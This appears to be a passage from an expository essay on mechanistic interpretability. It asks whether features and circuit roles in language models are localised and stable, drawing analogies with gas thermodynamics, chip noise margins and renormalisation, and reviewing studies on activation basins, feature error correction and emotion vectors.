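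The other possibility is that the role exists only in the researcher's description, which can be so broad that it covers several mechanisms and makes the role seem stable. One attention head in Llama-3.2-3B belongs to the circuits for all six of Li and Subramani's tasks. It attends strongly to digits in addition problems, to names in the "Mary and John" task and to "true" and "false" in logical expressions. Its role is the same every time if described as attending to the words that matter for the task, but a narrower description, such as finding names, fits only one task.

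A circuit's supposed role is more than a summary if it predicts what the model will do with prompts that weren't used to find the circuit. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a demanding example, which adds two short sentences about Mary to the middle of the prompt so that the right answer, "Mary", occurs three times and "John" only twice. If the circuit just suppresses the most frequent name, it should output "John". If it outputs "Mary", the supposed role leaves out something important. Wang and colleagues had already found that their model usually still ranked the right name above the other when both were repeated, which hints at such an omission.

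The evidence favours a stable role for copying, at least on the prompts tested. In the "Mary and John" task, the last step seems stable, but the way GPT-2 identifies the name may not be. For most other tasks, researchers have lists of components or neurons but don't know in detail what each one does, so it is too early to say whether their roles stay the same.

Researchers could learn more by transferring a signal between prompts than by measuring the overlap between two circuits. They would first specify the signal's role precisely, such as "this signal gives the position of the repeated name", and choose prompts for which rival procedures would give different answers. In GPT-2, for example, they could take the signal that marks "Kelly" as the second item and add it to "Daniel" in the sentence about Justin and Daniel, while removing the signals that normally guide the name mover head there.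 If the head then attended to "Daniel", it could use the same signal in both kinds of sentence. If not, its response to the signal would depend on the rest of the sentence.

Researchers could repeat the same test on language models that differ only in their random seeds, and on models of several sizes. They would fix the role and the permitted maps from activations to features before looking at the new models, and run the search on untrained copies as a baseline. If changing the variable had the predicted effect in most of the trained models, regardless of which heads and neurons carried it, the role would be a real regularity in how models learn the task. If each model needed a new variable, or if the models agreed only on ordinary prompts, the shared role would be the researchers' summary of several different mechanisms.

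## Where trained networks resemble a gas and where they do not

If a circuit's role stays the same while its parts vary, the role resembles the temperature of a gas, which stays the same while the atoms move. How well the comparison holds depends on whether networks also have the properties that make temperature usable: a huge number of similar parts, equilibrium, and laws that do not depend on the exact state of each part. A network could have some of these properties and lack others, and each has different consequences for where a feature is.

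### How many parts there are

If a feature is the average of N independent contributions, each varying by about its typical size, the average fluctuates by a fraction of roughly 1/√N. This is about 29% for the groups of 12 neurons in Yavuz's experiments, 1.6% for the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B, and 10⁻¹¹ for 10²² atoms. A feature that averages over a whole layer is therefore steady enough for many purposes, but still more than a billion times noisier than the temperature of a gas.

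The same numbers affect whether listing the parts is useful. One of 12 equal contributions makes up about 8% of the total, so removing it has a noticeable effect, and a list of all 12 would help locate the feature. One of 4,096 equal contributions makes up only 0.02%, and a list of them would be the whole layer. The roughly 200 neurons that reproduced subject–verb agreement in Llama are in between, with a fluctuation of about 7%.

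These figures are optimistic because they assume that the contributions are independent. If every pair of contributions has a correlation of ρ, the fraction becomes

√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

With 4,096 contributions and a correlation of only 0.01, this is 10% instead of 1.6%, and widening the layer would hardly reduce it. The atoms of a dilute gas are almost independent, but the units of a layer all respond to the same text, so small correlations seem likely. The contributions may also be very unequal, as in the layers with extremely large activations that Delisle and Tan studied.

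### Whether the parts are interchangeable

Neurons can't swap activations as freely as helium atoms can swap velocities, because the swap changes the network's output unless later neurons give both neurons the same weight. Training could still produce many neurons that are nearly copies of one another, and researchers can measure how similar they are.

Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, did this with a score from research on biomolecules. They reduced each neuron's activation to its sign, so that the state of a layer became a string of pluses and minuses, and counted how often each string φ occurred. If one keeps only some of the neurons, several strings become indistinguishable. The *mapping entropy* of the selection is

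S = Σ p(φ) log(p(φ) / p̄(φ))

where p(φ) is the real frequency of a string and p̄(φ) is the frequency it would have if all the strings that now look alike were equally common. For example, suppose two neurons agree 80% of the time and each is positive half the time. Keeping only one of them merges a string that occurs 40% of the time with one that occurs 10% of the time. The score compares both with 25% and comes to 0.19, using natural logarithms.

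The score is zero when strings that look alike are equally common. Physicists likewise assume that the microstates of an isolated gas at equilibrium are equally likely, so a low score means that the selected neurons summarise the layer somewhat as energy summarises a gas.

In one experiment, a "teacher" network with two hidden neurons generated examples, and a "student" with ten hidden neurons learned from them. If the student's neurons had been exact copies of the teacher's, the best selection would have contained only two of them, one copy of each teacher neuron. Training made them nearly exact copies, but the smallest selection that represented both teacher neurons equally contained four. With five teacher neurons and 25 student neurons, it contained 15. Slight differences made the copies statistically distinguishable, but the score doesn't measure whether those differences affect the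 output.

Another network had 30 hidden neurons and learned to sort patterns into two classes. Half of its neurons had weights concentrated on a small part of the input, and the other half had weights that alternated in sign across the whole input. Either half alone could tell the classes apart after Mele and colleagues readjusted the network's final threshold. Without that adjustment, accuracy would have been about 50%, because removing one half shifted the output so much. The halves contained similar information, but the network as trained couldn't substitute one for the other.

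When only 8 or 12 of the 30 neurons were kept, those with the lowest mapping entropy gave better accuracy than most random selections, but the advantage disappeared when 22 were kept. These neurons were therefore not interchangeable like the atoms in a gas at equilibrium, where any random sample is as good as another of the same size. The networks were tiny, but single units can matter in large models too, as the "say a capital" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B did. When units differ this much, a researcher who finds the important ones learns something that the feature's total value doesn't show.

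### Whether a network reaches equilibrium

An atom in a gas at ordinary pressure collides billions of times a second, always under the same laws, and the collisions soon erase almost everything about how the gas started except its energy. A forward pass of GPT-2 small goes through 12 layers once, each with its own weights, and the order of the layers matters. A model that erased the differences between its inputs would be useless, because its output has to depend on them.

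A network might nevertheless do something like settling down. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They gradually rotated an activation vector from ordinary text towards another direction, keeping its length the same, and passed every vector on the resulting circle through a few layers. Where a small rotation of the input barely moved the output, the layers were squeezing nearby states together. Activations from ordinary text lay in such regions, which they call *attracting basins*.

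They also built synthetic activations by drawing random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural ones. This method would perfectly imitate the velocities of atoms in a gas at equilibrium, because those velocities follow a Gaussian distribution. In the models, however, natural activations usually grew a little longer at each layer, while synthetic ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer of each model, this difference separated the two kinds almost completely, with scores of 0.965 to 0.997 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Natural activations therefore have structure that their mean and covariance don't capture.

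As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth came to resemble that of natural ones. The layers were reducing an artificial disturbance, which is the closest the experiments come to equilibrium. But a gas left alone approaches a single equilibrium, whereas these models had many basins. Moving from one natural activation towards another usually meant crossing a boundary where the layers pushed states apart. There was generally no such boundary between two synthetic activations.

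The basins were also related to meaning. In Llama, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three separate basins. When the researchers moved the activation at the first token of a reply into the basin for refusals, the model refused to explain why the sky is blue. To steer English text towards Chinese, they set the strength of each push so that the activation landed at the bottom of the next basin. On text unlike that used for tuning, the model's top choice was a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. This modest improvement suggests that the basins affect behaviour.

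In some of these experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed the preceding text to isolate the MLP blocks, so the results don't fully show how a model settles when attention is also bringing in information. Within that limit, they suggest a kind of location that the gas doesn't have. A basin is a region of activation space, and a feature could correspond to the model's activations being in that region even if no small group of neurons produces it.

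### Whether the next layer depends only on the feature

A law for features is *closed* if it requires no information about the detailed state of the system, like the law for the pressure of a gas. Under a closed law, the features at one layer would be enough to determine the features at the next.

Trained models can produce nearly the same output from very different detailed states. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually changed the activations for one prompt into those for another. The output stayed almost the same until the activations reached a boundary, where it changed. The path typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of MLP units switched sign along the way.

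The features researchers have listed may still not be the ones that matter. If an SAE's features captured everything that later layers use, replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction should barely change the model's predictions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) recounts an experiment by Wes Gurnee in which this replacement changed the predictions more than substituting a random vector at the same distance from the original did. The reconstruction error was therefore not harmless noise, and the dictionary's features did not form a closed set, though a better dictionary's might.

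Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, examine whether models protect features in particular. They reason that when features overlap in superposition, a network has to suppress the interference between them without suppressing the features themselves. It should therefore respond more readily to a push along one feature's direction than to a push of the same size spread over several features.

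They tested this by rotating an activation at an early layer and measuring how far the activations near the end of the model moved. Small rotations had little effect, and beyond a certain angle the effect became large. They found this angle for pairs of directions, such as wealth and gender, and for mixtures of the two. Let x be the size of the push along the first direction, as a fraction of the size that would be enough alone, and let y be the same for the second. The results fitted the curve

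xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p = 2, the model responds only to the overall size of the push (after this scaling), and neither direction is special. If p is larger than 2, a mixture has to be bigger than a push along either direction alone. For an even mixture, it has to be bigger by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

The median p in Gemma-2-9B was 2.30 for directions that represent concepts, 2.19 for SAE directions and about 2.0 for random ones. Five other models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, also had values above 2 for the concept directions. The preference for features is therefore real but small. With p = 2.30, an even mixture has to be about 5% larger, compared with 41% if each feature had its own sharp threshold and p were infinite.

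The true preference may be stronger, since imperfect estimates of the directions push p towards 2. In a small artificial network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found p between 3 and 3.4. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the correct ones. But searching for directions with a high p did not reliably find features in their preliminary experiments. They also point out that the model may be pulling activations back towards a curved surface on which natural activations lie, which wouldn't require features to be fixed directions.

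### What a computer chip adds to the comparison

A bit on a computer chip is also a many-to-one quantity, because a wide range of voltages counts as 0 and another range counts as 1, but a bit is still easy to locate. In an older standard for 5-volt chips, a component sending a 0 must keep its output below 0.4 volts, and the receiving component must accept anything below 0.8 volts as a 0. The 0.4-volt difference is a *noise margin*. If the wire picks up 0.3 volts of interference, the receiving component still reads a 0 and sends out a clean 0, so errors don't build up from one step to the next.

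| | Gas | Computer chip | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-to-one quantity | temperature | a bit | a feature, such as "the text is French" |
| Parts behind the quantity | about 10²² atoms in a litre | one wire and the transistors connected to it | from a few neurons to a whole layer |
| Interchangeable parts | yes | no, since each transistor has its own connections | partly, since some neurons are near-copies but others matter individually |
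| Settling | towards one equilibrium | towards one of two voltage levels on each wire | partly, towards many basins |
| Next step depends only on the quantity | yes, for laws such as the one for pressure | yes, within the noise margins | roughly, for small disturbances, but not for known lists of features |
| Location of the quantity | the gas as a whole | a particular wire | different for different features |

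The gas and the chip both have closed laws, but only the chip has quantities in particular small places. So even if a feature is many-to-one and later layers depend only on that feature, it may or may not be localised. Unlike the gas, the chip has parts with different jobs and fixed connections, and so does a trained network. The network's features could be localised like bits, even though they are never as sharp.

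However, engineers design a chip's noise margins and can look up which wire carries which bit. They also design a network's architecture, but optimisation sets the weights, and nobody specifies which features the network should have or how well it should protect them. In the experiments on stable regions, models with random weights had no such regions. The boundaries between regions appeared during training, and were sharper after more training and in larger models. Any margins a network has are therefore learned, and they may protect some features well and others hardly at all. Researchers have to measure them separately for each feature, and can't assume that a margin that holds for ordinary text also holds for unusual inputs.

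### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotions seem like good candidates for macroscopic features, because very different situations can all be frightening. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a feature can be easy to read and still behave quite unlike a temperature.

The researchers chose 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed the directions along which activations vary most in neutral text. The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user writes that they feel great after taking a painkiller. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams,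 raised the reading for "terrified" in later layers, although the user still sounded happy.

The vectors also influenced what the model did. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity by how often the model chose it, as in chess ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

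The emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters for the text at the current token, so their readings need not persist the way a bath's temperature does from one second to the next. When a user's feelings differed from those expected in the reply, the readings at the end of the user's message were almost uncorrelated with the readings just before the reply began (0.11). The readings just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply's emotional tone. In sentences about two people with different emotions, a later word such as "her" brought back the emotion of the person it referred to, but only in later layers, after the model had retrieved that emotion.

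The researchers also looked for a more lasting state by training a probe to detect a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. The probe's accuracy was between 39% and 83%, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents its readings were very low, and the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned peculiarities of its training dialogues. Sofroniew's team concluded that if a lasting state exists, it is either represented nonlinearly or implicit in the information that attention can retrieve from earlier tokens.

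A network can therefore track a character's emotions without a value that persists from token to token, because attention heads retrieve the relevant information from earlier tokens' activations when it is needed. So "fear" can have a fixed direction in a layer while a particular character's fear has no single location in the network's activations. A researcher who read the vector at one token would learn which emotion was relevant there, but might learn nothing about the character's state a sentence later.

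### Exact laws for training

Some researchers have tried to turn the comparison with physics into exact laws. Many of these laws describe how a network's weights change during training, rather than what its activations represent afterwards. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It proposes a "learning mechanics" that would be the physics of deep learning, while mechanistic interpretability would be the biology.

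Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics…*, derived the closest match to a gas so far, a law for training. It applies to networks whose output doesn't change if one multiplies all their weights by the same positive number. Random variation between batches of training data keeps pushing the weights about, which tends to make them larger, while a rule called weight decay keeps shrinking them. If the noise is equally strong in every direction that matters, the overall size of the weights settles at a radius r with

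r² = T(d − 1) / λ

Here T measures the strength of the noise, d is the number of weights and λ is the strength of the decay. If we call λ the pressure p and r²/2 the volume V, this becomes

pV = ((d − 1)/2) T

which has the same form as the ideal gas law. The weights of a network interact strongly, unlike the atoms of an ideal gas, so it is surprising that the law holds at all. But a microstate here is a complete set of weights, and the temperature is the noise in training. The law gives no information about which features the trained network has or where they are.

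Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, work out exactly when a few quantities are enough to predict training. Their condition is that any two sets of weights with the same values of those quantities must also give them the same rates of change. Their simplest example is a network with two weights, a and w, whose output is u = aw and whose target is 2. Training changes the output at the rate

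du/dt = (2 − u)(a² + w²)

With a = w = 1, the output is 1 and rises at a rate of 2. With a = 2 and w = ½, the output is also 1, but it rises at a rate of 4.25. The output alone is therefore not enough to predict how it will change. Adding the quantity K = a² + w² makes the prediction possible, but the description then has as many quantities as the network has weights, so it is no simpler than tracking the two weights themselves.

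In a larger example, a network with 240 hidden neurons and 720 parameters learned from three inputs, and only fifteen averages over its neurons were needed to predict its outputs during training with an error of about 10⁻¹³. Across networks with 60 to 1,920 neurons, the difference from an infinitely wide network fell almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the width, as it would for averages over independent atoms.

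The 15 averages work only as long as no neuron switches on or off for any of the three inputs, and they determine the outputs for those inputs alone. For a large class of such networks, a smooth summary that exactly determines the output for every possible input needs at least two thirds as many numbers as the network has parameters. A network may therefore have no short summary of everything it does, even if a short summary gives a few of its outputs exactly.

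### Renormalisation and a trained network's features

Physicists have a general method for finding out which details drop out of large-scale laws, called *renormalisation*. A textbook example is a row of small magnets that each point up or down, where K measures how strongly neighbours tend to align. If one averages over both positions of every second magnet, the remaining magnets form a row of the same kind with a new coupling K′, given by

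tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Starting from K = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66 and then to 0.35. After many steps it is close to zero, so distant magnets hardly affect one another. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks under such steps and relevant if it grows.

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) applies a version of this to grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to generalise. It merges 500 neurons into 250 blocks and tracks two couplings. Small changes in the couplings grew as neurons were merged, so both count as relevant. The analysis again concerns training. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) notes that some earlier work defined such steps only for untrained networks, and that the methods for trained ones left out rescaling, which makes successive descriptions comparable. It adds a rescaling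 step.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) is the proposal that bears most directly on features. It is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its main goal is *separation of scales*, a guarantee that if a chosen set of coarse features stays fixed, changes to everything else can alter a chosen behaviour by no more than a stated amount. Such a guarantee would be a closed law with a known margin of error. It would also partly address Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry that a short explanation omits the rare cases that matter for safety, because it would limit how much the omitted details could change the behaviour.

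Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that neural networks are strictly renormalisable, and they list several obstacles. The neighbours in a row of magnets are obvious, but there is no agreed measure of distance between the parts of a network. A bad choice can make matters worse. For example, removing magnets from a two-dimensional grid in the simplest way gives an exact result, but one with interactions between magnets that are far apart. Physics also has details that look irrelevant because they shrink at every step, yet decisively affect the large-scale result, and a network could have features like this. The researchers expect the first guarantees to hold only in toy models and under restricted conditions.

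As a rougher check on real models, researchers could now hold a feature's value fixed, replace the rest of the activation with values from many other real inputs, and record the largest change in the behaviour the feature is supposed to control. The experiments on basins and error correction come close to this, but they measure responses to artificial changes in activations and mostly report typical cases. A guarantee would have to cover the worst case, which a search over many inputs could miss.
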